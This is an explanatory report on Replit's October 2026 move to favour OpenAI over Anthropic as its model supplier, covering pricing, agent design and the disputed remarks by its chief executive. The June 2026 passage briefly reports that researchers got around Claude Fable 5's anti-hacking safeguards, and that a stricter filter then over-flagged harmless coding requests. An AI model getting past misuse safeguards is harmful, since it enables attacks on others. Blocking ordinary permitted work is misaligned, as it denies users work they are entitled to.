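# Replit's turn from Anthropic to OpenAI (October 2026)

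## How Replit buys and uses AI models

Replit is an American company that sells tools for building software. A customer describes an application in ordinary language, and Replit's main product, Replit Agent, plans it, writes the code, tests it and publishes the result on the web. This is commonly called vibe coding, a term that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, dislikes. The AI models that write the code come from other companies, including Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In October 2026 Masad said at a technology conference that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic and now partnered with OpenAI. Days later he reportedly called OpenAI the preferred partner and said that users could still choose Anthropic's models. How much those two remarks conflict depends on what a company like Replit does with a model supplier.

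### The company

Masad founded Replit in 2016. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, it started as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. Replit still runs in a browser, but customers no longer do most of the coding themselves, and the company now tries to attract people who have never programmed. Asplund's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* lists Coinbase, Zillow and Mercedes-Benz among the companies whose business staff use it to build internal tools and prototypes. Replit says it has more than 50 million users and that 85 percent of the Fortune 500 build on its platform. Neither figure separates paying subscribers from other users.

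In March 2026 Replit raised $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion. Six months earlier it had been valued at $3 billion (Bacudo, 2026, *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation*). The investment firm Georgian led the round, and Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue and the Qatar Investment Authority joined it.

Replit's revenue is less certain. The company disclosed none with the March round, though it says it is on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Annual recurring revenue is roughly the current month's subscription income times twelve, so in a fast-growing company it is well above the money collected over the past year. Asplund's firm, Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated about $253 million for October 2025, up from $16 million at the end of 2024. Komo, a directory of AI products, lists $525 million for April 2026. That figure fits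 the trend, but a directory entry is weak evidence, and reaching $1 billion from there would mean nearly doubling in eight months.

### One request, from prompt to published page

Suppose a barber wants a page where customers can book a haircut. She subscribes to Replit's Core plan at $20 a month (the Pro plan costs $100, according to *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* by Forlini, 2026) and types her request into a chat box. Unless she changes the setting, she is in Free Mode, the default for paying subscribers since August 2026. Free Mode runs on an inexpensive OpenAI model and doesn't use her credits, the monthly allowance in her subscription that pays for the more powerful models. Power Mode and Max Mode do use credits, according to Replit's *Agent Modes*.

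Her sentence goes first to the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and memory. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or start a database, and it retains nothing between requests. In a typical coding agent, the harness combines the user's sentence with standing instructions, the relevant project files and a list of tools. It then sends everything to a supplier's model through an API, the paid interface that companies such as Replit use to send requests.

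The model replies with more text, either some code or an instruction to use one of the tools, and the harness carries it out. The code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from other customers' projects. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes the system that does this for hundreds of millions of projects. If the code fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model in another call, receives a correction and tries again. For the barber's page, the harness also has to set up a database of appointments. Replit Agent sets up databases without asking the user to do anything, according to *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*, an undated Anthropic customer story.

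The next step is testing. Since the version called Agent 3, the agent has periodically opened the application in a browser, tried it out and fixed what doesn't work. Replit claims in *Introducing Agent 3* that its own testing system is three times faster and ten times more cost-effective than models that operate a computer directly. When the barber is satisfied, she publishes the page, and Replit hosts it. The company supplies the cloud infrastructure as well as the code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026).

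Only the model call depends on Anthropic or OpenAI. The chat box, the harness, the testing and the publishing tools stay in place when the model changes, and a subscriber using a paid mode can switch models between messages. That makes a supplier far easier to replace than a database in the middle of a large company. Models still aren't interchangeable, because instructions that suit one can suit another badly. Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to compare performance and cost, according to Vaezipoor in *Vibe Check*. ViBench is a public benchmark that tests whether AI-built web applications work for a user, and Georgian, where Vaezipoor works, built it with Replit.

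### Where the tokens go, and who pays

Suppliers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. They charge for both input and output, usually several times more per token for output.

Agents use a lot of input because the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the earlier conversation each time. If each step of the barber's job adds 2,000 tokens of code, messages and test results, the record is 40,000 tokens long after 20 steps. But the first call carries 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and so on up to 40,000, for a total of 420,000. Harnesses trim old material and suppliers discount repeated text, so the real bill is lower than that total implies. Still, a long job costs far more than its length suggests, and every failed test adds another round.

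Larger jobs multiply this again. Replit Missions, which Replit (2026) introduced in November, puts many agents to work on one goal within a budget the customer sets. In Replit's own example, the agents built an internal monitoring system in two days on a $3,000 budget.

Replit pays its model supplier for tokens but charges users of Replit Agent by the checkpoint, a saved stage of completed work. Each checkpoint once cost a flat $0.25. Replit replaced that fee with what it calls effort-based pricing, under which a small fix costs less and a complex build costs more. According to Replit's *AI billing*, each request now produces one checkpoint, priced according to the complexity of the work. Users can also send the same prompt to four models at once and compare the answers, for about the price of four runs.

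In Free Mode, subscribers pay nothing beyond their $20 or $100 subscription, up to an allowance. Replit has to pay for the tokens out of that subscription money, so it is the first to benefit when its supplier cuts prices.

But price changes pass directly to the barber if her page itself contains AI, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions about opening hours. Each question uses tokens, even long after the page is built. Replit offers to manage this access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It holds the account with the supplier and deducts the public API price from the barber's credits.

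### The models on sale

Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes. For a long time there were three: Haiku for cheap, fast work, Sonnet for most tasks and Opus for hard ones. Claude Fable 5 arrived above Opus in June 2026, and Jozefiak's *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026) describes the whole range as having shifted up a rung. Fable 5 came out at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus, according to *Claude Fable 5 available in Agent Builder*, a notice from NinjaCat, which offers the model in its own product.

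OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, on sale by July 2026, also has three sizes: Luna is the cheapest, Terra is in the middle and Sol is the most powerful. OpenAI keeps these names from one generation to the next. Replit added GPT-6 Sol to its menu on September 25 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's weekly notices. GPT-6 Astra, the top model of its generation, came out in early September. Astra does not appear in Replit's notices from late August to mid-November, which include new versions of Luna, Terra and Sol but may not list every model.

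The coding tool Kiro, which also resells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, publishes a cost multiplier for each model. These multipliers may not match what Replit pays, but readers can use them to compare the two companies' models on one scale.

| Model | Supplier | On sale by | Kiro's cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | July 2026 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Early October 2026 | 1.3 |
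| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Late September 2026 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | July 2026 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Early September 2026 | 6.0 |

OpenAI's Luna costs a tenth as much as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 here. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs less than half as much as OpenAI's Sol, and Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Kiro's *Available models*. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic is cheaper therefore depends on which models a company compares, and for which tasks.

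Replit has long bought models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. At the end of July 2026, Replit's *Model selector* offered 17 models: seven versions of Claude, four OpenAI models, two from Google and four from Chinese developers. Claude accounted for five of the seven models in the most expensive of the three modes. The cheapest mode included Luna but no version of Claude.

### What "working with" a supplier can mean

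In its plainest sense, Replit's turn from Anthropic to OpenAI would mean a change in whose models it buys. A company can buy a model from its developer or through a cloud provider that rents it out. Anthropic's customer story describes Replit as a major user of Claude on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for renting models. Such a customer sends its requests to Google and pays Google, so it can use Claude heavily while doing little business directly with Anthropic. The models a company buys also don't necessarily show which developer it prefers. In mid-November 2026, weeks after Masad's remarks, Replit's *Enterprise model controls* still required corporate administrators to keep at least one model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google switched on.

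A supplier can also provide the default model, which customers get if they do not choose one. In April 2026, Replit put Claude Opus 4.7 behind Power mode, then its top setting (Replit, 2026). In August, it renamed that mode Max and gave the name Power to the old Economy mode. OpenAI's Luna became the default in Free Mode, which has a much wider reach, and users cannot pick another model without leaving that mode.

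It has become harder to tell from outside which models Replit uses by default. Since August 26, 2026, Replit has offered model routing, which automatically chooses a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost. Core and Pro subscribers can still choose a model by hand (Replit, *Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). For those who don't, Replit could move most of its spending from one supplier to another without changing the menu of models.

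On August 19, 2026, OpenAI and Replit jointly announced Free Mode. OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026) includes statements from both chief executives. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that it was "the first of many launches" the two companies would do together. A preferred partner here means the supplier that a platform favours for defaults and joint launches, though not necessarily its only supplier.

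Lastly, the two companies may have a negotiated commercial agreement, which can set discounts, minimum spending, early access to new models or shared marketing. Outsiders seldom see the terms, and a joint launch is poor evidence of a private discount. Catasta attributed Free Mode to an 80 percent cut in Luna's price on July 30, but OpenAI made that cut for developers using its API generally. A company can also let a negotiated agreement lapse and keep buying the same models at the public price.

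## What Replit's chief executive said in October 2026, and what was disputed

On Thursday, October 15, 2026, Masad said on stage at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco, that Replit was no longer working with Anthropic and now had OpenAI as its partner. An unnamed source said the Anthropic partnership was still in place. On October 16, Replit added another Claude model to its menu, and by the evening of October 17 Masad had restated his position in milder terms.

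### The remarks on stage

Masad gave three reasons for the change: cost, the quality of the partnership and the performance of the models. On performance, he said he thought ChatGPT was better now, according to *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic* (Rockweew, 2026), an article for the Brazilian site TecStudio. ChatGPT is OpenAI's consumer product, but Replit buys the underlying models through the API, so Masad presumably meant those models.

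Masad cited public and private benchmarks in which OpenAI's Sol and Astra models beat the competition at building applications from scratch. Outsiders can check only the public ones, which probably include Replit's own ViBench. Astra is missing from Replit's release notices, so it may not have been available to Replit's customers.

Building from scratch is only part of what Replit's customers do. *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026), a German report carried by the site FinanzNachrichten, attributes a broader claim to Masad, that OpenAI's models give consistently better results at vibe coding. That would also cover repairs and later changes. The barber from the previous section needs to build a booking page only once, but she may change her prices and opening hours for years, and a model that writes the best first version could be worse at changing it without breaking something.

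Masad had already raised cost in August, when he thanked OpenAI for the price cuts that let Replit offer Free Mode to millions of users. The quality of the partnership is much harder to judge from outside, and Rockweew's article contains no example of what OpenAI did better than Anthropic.

According to Rockweew, Masad also said that Replit had until recently been one of Anthropic's five largest customers. The article has no figure for the size of the account. Replit could have left the top five because it spent less on Claude, or because other customers' spending grew faster.

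### When he said it

Accounts of the talk give different dates. Rockweew gives "Thursday (17)", but October 17 was a Saturday. Another account gives October 16. The Moscone Center's listing, *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*, gives the conference dates as October 13 to 15, which rules out both. October 15 was a Thursday, and EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* also places a talk by Masad at a San Francisco conference that day.

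The later dates probably come from the coverage. البديل's Arabic report, *مسعد ينهي شراكة Replit مع Anthropic ويتجه لـ OpenAI* (2026), went online at 00:23 on October 17 in a time zone three hours ahead of UTC. In San Francisco it was still the afternoon of October 16, the day after the talk.

The remark doesn't look like a planned company announcement. The EconoTimes article is about a different subject, how Replit's agents collect the code and tickets behind a customer's complaint while employees decide what to reply and whether the software needs changing. Masad called this a "self-driving company". Replit's weekly notice of October 16 covered a new Claude model, a directory of consultants and ways for large companies to run Replit in their own cloud, but contained nothing about a change of supplier.

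### The denial and the clarification

The denial came from one unnamed source, but Rockweew attributes it to "sources" close to the company, and *Streit um Partnerschaft* attributes it to insiders. البديل gives a weaker version, in which the partnership reportedly continues in part. The three reports make the same few claims, which Rockweew credits to TechCrunch, so they probably repeat one person's statement and shouldn't count as three confirmations.

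The anonymous denial is weak evidence, because the source might have seen a contract or might only have known that Replit still offered Claude. Anthropic could have cleared this up, but Rockweew quotes nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI.

According to Rockweew, Masad narrowed the claim after the panel, saying that OpenAI was now Replit's preferred partner for powering Replit Agent and that users could still choose Claude or other supported models. He also described Replit as neutral about models. Since Replit has a preferred partner, "neutral" can only mean that it sells models from several suppliers.

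Rockweew's article appeared at 04:32 UTC on October 18, still the evening of October 17 in California. Masad must therefore have made the clarification within about two days of the talk. The article quotes him in Portuguese and does not mention whether he was writing a post, answering a reporter or speaking to someone at the conference, so his exact English wording is uncertain.

Afterwards he gave the same reasons as on stage (performance, economics and the strength of the partnership), but he now used them to justify putting OpenAI first, a much smaller step than ending work with Anthropic. If OpenAI's models are somewhat cheaper and somewhat better at most tasks, that justifies favouring them, but not taking Claude away from customers whose work it does better, especially when they pay for it with their own credits.

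Most headlines kept the stronger version of the claim. Rockweew's headline describes Replit as abandoning Anthropic, although its article explains that Claude is still available. البديل's headline describes Masad as ending the partnership. The German headline is more careful, since it opens with the dispute and attributes the break to Masad.

Rockweew called the change a significant blow to Anthropic and said customers in this market have no lasting loyalty because they choose on cost and performance. It also noted that Anthropic has recovered from losses before, and that cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek compete with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It said developers in Brazil might get a faster model but had no guarantee that Replit would pass on any savings.

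Masad's words on stage could mean that Replit had stopped buying Claude, that a commercial agreement had ended, or that Replit had changed its default model. The evidence for each reading is very different.

### Whether Replit stopped buying Claude

Replit kept adding Claude models in October 2026. On October 16 it added Claude Haiku 5.5, which Core and Pro subscribers could choose in Power Mode, according to the notices that Releasebot republishes. It had already added Opus 5.5 on September 25 and Sonnet 5.5 on October 2. From September 25 to October 30, Replit's notices list four additions from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. A company winding down one of the two suppliers would be unlikely to add models so evenly.

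Offering these models also means buying them, since Replit has to pay for the tokens whenever a subscriber picks one.

The Haiku notice is weaker evidence about Replit's plans, because engineers may have prepared the addition before Masad spoke. Later notices, up to November 13, list only one more model for the agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. But Claude stayed available. In mid-November, corporate administrators still had to keep at least one Anthropic model switched on. In late November, Replit's documentation still had instructions for choosing a model by hand in Power and Max modes. The screenshots there include Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but they are probably older than the talk, because newer versions had come out in September.

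The latest evidence is a status notice titled "Anthropic Models Facing Issues", which Replit posted on December 2, nearly seven weeks after the talk. According to a copy in outages.live's *Replit* (2026), part of a feed that collects companies' status notices, the trouble began at 03:54 UTC. Twenty-seven minutes later, Replit wrote that it had identified the root cause and was pushing a fix. It did not name the cause, but since it could push a fix itself, the fault may have been in its own connection to the models and not at Anthropic.

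The incident was one of 23 that outages.live counted for Replit over 90 days, so it doesn't suggest that Replit was neglecting Claude in particular. The status notice does confirm that Replit was still supplying Anthropic's models in December, but it doesn't show how many requests they handled.

### Whether a commercial agreement ended

The dispute over Masad's statement about Anthropic remains open. His clarification covered OpenAI's new status and the choice of models on the menu. In the words Rockweew quotes, he neither withdrew the statement nor mentioned a contract with Anthropic.

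Masad and the unnamed source could both be right. If Replit had a contract with Anthropic that ran until the end of the year, and Masad had decided not to renew it, he could say that the companies no longer worked together, meaning that joint projects had stopped, and someone who had seen the contract could truthfully reply that it was still in force. البديل's version, in which the partnership continues in part, would fit that situation.

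A negotiated discount or marketing deal may also have already lapsed, leaving Replit paying the public price. Or Replit may have been buying Claude mainly through Google Cloud, as it did in Anthropic's customer story, and have had few direct dealings with Anthropic left to end. Either explanation would be compatible with both Masad's statement on stage and a subscriber choosing Haiku the next day. The continued sale of Claude is consistent with all of these explanations, and no evidence favours one over the others.

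### Whether the default changed

The visible move in Replit's defaults towards OpenAI came in August, with Free Mode. Replit's notices from October 16 to November 13 don't show OpenAI replacing Anthropic as the default, although Rockweew presents the October talk as the moment this happened.

Replit could still have shifted work from Claude to OpenAI's models without the notices showing it, because model routing lets it do so without changing the menu. Large companies' workspaces have used routing by default since late August, according to Releasebot. Such a shift would fit Masad's phrase about a preferred partner for powering Replit Agent better than any change to the menu does.

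Rockweew expects anyone who doesn't choose a model to get one from OpenAI. That is right for Free Mode, but in the paid modes it depends on the routing. Rockweew also writes that the change drastically reduces Anthropic's income from Replit, but gives no figure. Testing that claim would require knowing each supplier's share of Replit's requests and spending before and after the change.

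## Replit's use of Claude before October 2026

Replit was an early user of OpenAI's GPT-3, but it built Replit Agent around Anthropic's models. Claude did the agent's main coding work from 2024, and customers had no menu for choosing a different model until July 2026. Replit's president was still speaking at Anthropic's events in May 2026.

### From the first agent to Agent 4

Replit had a prototype of its agent in early 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and Replit released the agent's first version in September. In Anthropic's customer story *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud*, which mentions a model from April 2026, Catasta dates Replit's choice of Claude to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and says Anthropic has had the best coding models ever since. In a spring 2025 interview, which survives as a machine transcript titled *Building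 Replit Agent v2*, he said new models were only part of what made the agent possible and credited the rest to the harness Replit had built.

The closest joint launch came in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and Replit launched the second version of its agent the next day. Replit's blog post, excerpted in PulseAugur's *Replit launches AI Agent v2 with real-time design preview*, described the launch as "in partnership with" Anthropic's. But Replit also insisted that it had rebuilt the agent from the ground up, not just changed the model, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites in *What's new with Replit Agent v2*. That week Replit also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet to paying users of a second product, the Advanced Assistant, according to Replit's *February 28, 2025* (2025).

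| Version | Launch | Claude model | Reported time working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Replit Agent | September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A couple of minutes |
| Agent v2 | February 25, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4 | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Agent 3 | September 2025 | None named at launch | Up to 200 minutes |
| Agent 4 | March 11, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and, from April, Opus 4.7 | More than 6 hours |

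Going by the release dates, Replit launched at most one version of its agent on the same day as a new Claude model, although Anthropic's customer story lists same-day launches among the benefits of Claude, as if they were regular. Even that version, Agent v2, seems to have come out a day late. Agent 3 came out between two Anthropic releases, and Replit named no Claude model in its launch notice. Agent 4 came out three weeks after Sonnet 4.6, based on the model's release date in the directory LLM Reference.

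Replit moved faster when it only had to replace the model in an existing agent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025, and on May 23 Replit announced that its agent was already running on it.

### Buying from Anthropic through Google

Replit adopted an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Google's Vertex AI to run its agent, according to Google Cloud's undated *Replit: From idea to application in minutes*. That version was released in October 2024, a month after the agent, so the agent may have worked differently in its first few weeks.

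Replit already hosted its customers' applications on Google Cloud, so using Claude there meant it had only one vendor to deal with. It also got early access to new Claude features through Vertex AI, which helped it plan its own releases, according to the older of Anthropic's two customer stories. In the newer story, Agent 4 still runs on Google Cloud, so the arrangement lasted at least into April 2026.

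Google earned money when Replit used Claude, but it also sells its own Gemini models. In December 2025 Replit signed a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud to use more of its services and offer Google's models on Replit's platform. The Decoder's *Google Cloud enters multi-year partnership with Replit* describes the deal as Google's attempt to strengthen its position against Anthropic and others. In April 2026 Replit Agent went on sale in Google Cloud's marketplace, where large companies could pay for it through their existing Google accounts (Replit, *April 17, 2026*).

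Although Replit used Claude through Google, it also worked directly with Anthropic. Catasta compared receiving an early preview of an Anthropic model to getting "a shiny toy at Christmas", and said the joint launch had brought Replit a burst of publicity. If the two companies had few direct dealings by October 2026, that was a recent change.

### What Claude did inside the product

Anthropic published both customer stories to sell Claude, and neither explains how the results were measured. The newer one contains plain errors. It gives Replit's user count as more than 50 million in one passage and more than 40 million in another. It also describes $240 million in annual recurring revenue first as the level Replit reached and later as the level it grew from.

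Agent 4 used Sonnet 4.6 for long stretches of ordinary development and Opus 4.7 for harder design decisions and changes that affected many files. For the barber's booking page, Opus might design the appointment storage so that two customers can't book the same slot, and Sonnet would then write the form, the calendar and the database code.

Anthropic's account is hardest to reconcile with Replit's on the subject of testing. Generated applications often look finished when they aren't. For example, the barber's "Book" button may appear on the page but do nothing. In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30 percent of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every application had at least one broken feature, according to Catasta's talk *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy* (2025). He gave no sample size. Most of Replit's customers can't read code and don't enjoy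 clicking through every page, so the agent has to find these faults itself.

One way for a model to test an app is computer use, in which it looks at a screenshot, decides where to click, looks at the next screenshot and so on. Anthropic has sold this ability since late 2024, and in spring 2025 Catasta expected to use it for testing. Replit ended up relying mainly on test programs, with screenshots and computer use as the fallback. When the main agent needs a check, it starts a second agent with a fresh memory. The second agent writes a short program in Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. The program might book a haircut for Tuesday at ten, reload the page and check that the appointment is still there. The second agent can also read the logs and look directly in the database. The main agent receives only the final observation, which keeps its own record short, and Replit can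 run the saved program again after later changes.

Anthropic attributes the testing system to Claude's vision, and repeats the figures (3 times faster and 10 times more cost-effective than computer use) that Replit had already claimed for "our proprietary testing system". Catasta's explanation fits Replit's version better. A single program can carry out dozens of clicks without a new model call for each, which probably accounts for most of the saving. Claude may well have written those programs, but another model that is good at code could also write them. In his talk, Catasta said the system was roughly ten times better on both speed and cost, which doesn't match the published figure for speed. The speed and cost figures don't measure how many faults the tests catch.

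Anthropic also credits Claude with a feature that builds other agents. A customer describes a routine job, such as sending the barber tomorrow's appointments every evening, and Replit Agent creates an agent to do it on a schedule or through a messaging service such as Slack. Mastra, which makes software for building and running agents, also claims some credit for the feature. It reports that Replit raised success rates from 80 to 96 percent by using Mastra's system for keeping long jobs running, together with Inngest, another company's product. Anthropic and Mastra could both have contributed, since the model writes the new agent and other software keeps it running.

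Anthropic also describes sessions of more than six hours as a tenfold improvement on earlier agents, but six hours is less than twice the 200 minutes that Replit advertised for Agent 3. The increase from Agent v2 to Agent 3 was roughly tenfold, and Replit advertised Agent 3 as ten times more autonomous than its predecessor. The longest session that Anthropic describes lasted about 400 minutes and produced more than 36,000 lines of code for one especially heavy user, so six hours may be closer to a record than to a normal job.

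### May and June 2026

On May 6, 2026, Catasta presented ViBench at Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco. Hannah Moran of Anthropic joined him to discuss how good tests help a company adopt new models, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026). The appearance shows that the companies were on good terms five months before Masad's remarks. It was not evidence of special status for Replit, because Cursor and Cognition, which also make coding agents, had speakers on the same programme.

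In June, Replit launched High Effort, a mode that spent more on reasoning when a job needed it. It ran on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale. By late July, Replit had replaced the separate mode with an effort slider on each model. According to its documentation from that time, the agent at higher effort calls its most capable models only for hard requests, which can double the cost of the hardest tasks but often adds almost nothing to the cost of simple ones.

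Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the US government placed it under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, even inside the United States. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended the model for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. Access returned on July 1. High Effort could therefore have run on Fable 5 for at most about four days in June.

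Anthropic only partly restored access to Fable 5 for customers like Replit. It restored access through its own services first, and promised only that Google Cloud and the other cloud providers would follow as quickly as possible. It had also added a stricter filter, which it said flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Replit's customers mostly code and debug, so they were more likely than most to pay for Fable 5 and get an answer from Opus 4.8.

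Opus and Sonnet stayed available throughout the suspension, and Replit still tied its product more closely to Anthropic's. On June 19, with Fable 5 still offline, it announced that people could create and update Replit applications from inside a conversation with Claude, according to Replit's *June 19, 2026* (2026). They could also send a design from Claude Design straight to Replit, where it opened as a running application. Anthropic was now a source of customers as well as a supplier. In September, Replit also let users of Meta's Muse create Replit applications, according to Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026).

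### How much Replit depended on Claude

Neither Anthropic nor Replit gives a percentage for Claude's share of the work in these accounts. Masad's claim that Replit was once among Anthropic's five largest customers concerns Replit's importance to Anthropic, not how much of the work Claude did.

The best evidence for 2025 is Catasta's spring interview, in which he called Claude 3.7 Sonnet the foundation of the agent and the main source of its intelligence. Smaller, faster models handled side tasks where speed mattered more than quality, and customers could not change any of them. Replit was then on track for about a million new applications a month, practically all of which must have depended on Claude for the main work. Google was the other supplier with a visible role. Sun (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agent and Gemini 1.5 Flash helped with Replit Assistant, a tool for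 improving and fixing code. Her article came out in December 2025, but those models date from 2024.

Changing supplier would have been difficult because Catasta's team had put a lot of effort into fitting its instructions to one model. He said it would be "very hard" to go from one set to three. Replit had tested DeepSeek's models, but saw little point in adapting open models when the leading labs were making a large advance every couple of months.

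The quality of the model also mattered more as fewer customers edited code by hand. About one user in four did so when the first agent came out, and one in ten by spring 2025. Catasta wanted the share to reach zero. A programmer can fix the mistakes of a slightly worse model, but a barber who can't code may leave Replit if her booking page breaks.

At the end of July 2026, a little over a year later, Replit began letting customers choose the agent's main model. In Economy, then the middle mode, two of the six named models were Claude models. Replit had evidently found a way to support many models at once, whether by writing more instructions or because newer models needed less careful handling. Catasta had predicted that other laboratories would soon train their models to use tools and work alone for longer, as Anthropic had.

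Claude was most dominant among the more expensive models that Replit offered, but customers could already choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there, or Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Removing Claude from software that customers had already built would have been harder. Replit's guide to making an agent used the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers, and an application built that way keeps using Claude when Replit changes supplier.

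## The August 2026 partnership with OpenAI and Free Mode

OpenAI supplied models to Replit for years before Masad's remarks in October 2026, but for much of that time Replit used them for smaller jobs than Claude. That changed on August 19, 2026, when the two companies announced Free Mode and an OpenAI model became the default for Core and Pro subscribers.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5.6

GPT-3 came out in 2020, four years before Replit released its agent. OpenAI describes Replit as an early user that built with its models when programming in ordinary language was just beginning. It doesn't say what Replit built or how much it bought, and a company announcing a partnership has a reason to make it sound as if the two had worked closely in the past.

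In spring 2025, Replit's *Pricing* page offered Core subscribers both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Customers couldn't change the agent's models then, so GPT-4o was presumably for Replit's other tools. In January 2026, Replit added GPT-5.2 to AI Integrations, the service that connects customers' own applications to AI models. After that, the barber could have used GPT-5.2 for the chatbot on her booking page while Claude wrote the page.

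### The price cut of July 30

OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 series to a small group of partners in June 2026 and released it more widely in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the company designed Luna for high-volume work where cost matters, and the model roughly corresponds to the "nano" size in earlier GPT-5 families. The launch prices below come from OpenAI's June announcement, as quoted by Willison (2026), and the later prices from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

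| Model | Launch price per million tokens (input / output) | Price from July 30 (input / output) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $5.00 / $30.00 | None |

Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products and platform, told Forlini that the cuts came from running the model more efficiently, not simply from a new supply of computing power. Under human direction, Sol itself rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on OpenAI's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments that improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

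Even if those two gains don't overlap, they lower the cost per token by only about 30 percent, which is much too little to explain Luna's new price. OpenAI also credits years of other improvements, without giving figures, but most of those years came before Luna went on sale. The cut came three weeks after the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), and Luna is unlikely to have become five times cheaper to run in that time. OpenAI probably either launched Luna with a comfortable margin or accepted a thinner one in July.

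Competition is the most likely reason for the price cuts. Axios points to cheaper Chinese models, which had put pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also cites these models as a factor, and adds that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's. The difference between the cuts to Luna and Terra fits this explanation. General improvements in OpenAI's systems should have helped both models, but OpenAI made by far the larger cut at the cheap end of the market, where the Chinese models compete.

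In OpenAI's announcement, Catasta called Luna the closest thing yet to "intelligence too cheap to meter" and said it was making products possible that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. He probably knew about the new price beforehand, since his words appeared on the day of the price cut. Free Mode followed 20 days later.

### What the companies announced, and what they left out

Catasta and Sottiaux told Forlini that their companies wanted to make capable, affordable models available to as many people as possible, including those with no technical background. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an entrepreneurial boom if anyone with internet access could build a product. Masad wanted a hundred times as many people to be able to build software, and OpenAI called the cost of models one of the last barriers to that goal.

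Catasta said that Replit was working "more and more closely with OpenAI" and promised many joint product launches, but neither company named the next product or gave a date for it.

There is no clear sign of a second joint launch by early December. The OpenAI models that Replit added to its menu in the autumn look like ordinary updates, since it added Claude models in the same weeks. Replit Missions would have been an obvious candidate in November, but Replit did not present it as a launch with OpenAI.

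The August announcement also contained no promise of exclusivity. Luna was the only model powering Free Mode, but Forlini noted that developers could typically use many models through Replit. Two days later, Replit let corporate administrators set a separate policy for each model supplier, according to Replit's *August 21, 2026* (2026). Replit would have had little reason to build this feature if it had been about to move to a single supplier.

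Replit and OpenAI also did not disclose the length of their agreement, any minimum spending or any discount below the public price. OpenAI's page lists the API as the product Replit uses, so Replit may have been a large customer paying the public price. Neither company announced that Replit would stop using Anthropic's models. The August deal therefore supports Masad's later description of OpenAI as the preferred partner, but it did not require Replit to stop working with Anthropic.

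### What a subscriber pays at each step

Suppose the barber starts her booking page in Free Mode on the $20 Core plan. She can discuss the idea, have the agent build the page and later ask for small changes, all without using credits. Catasta reasons that many tasks don't need the most capable models. Replit's *Build with Free Mode* advises customers to ask for one screen or feature at a time and test each before continuing. That makes the allowance last longer and probably suits a small model, which has less to get wrong in each request.

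The allowance resets every five hours, but there is also a weekly limit, which is higher on the $100 Pro plan. In November, Replit promised on its price page that Core subscribers would get up to 30 hours of chat and up to 60 projects in Free Mode, according to Toolradar's *Replit Pricing 2026* (2026). If the barber reaches a limit, she can wait for the reset or switch to Power or Max Mode and use her credits.

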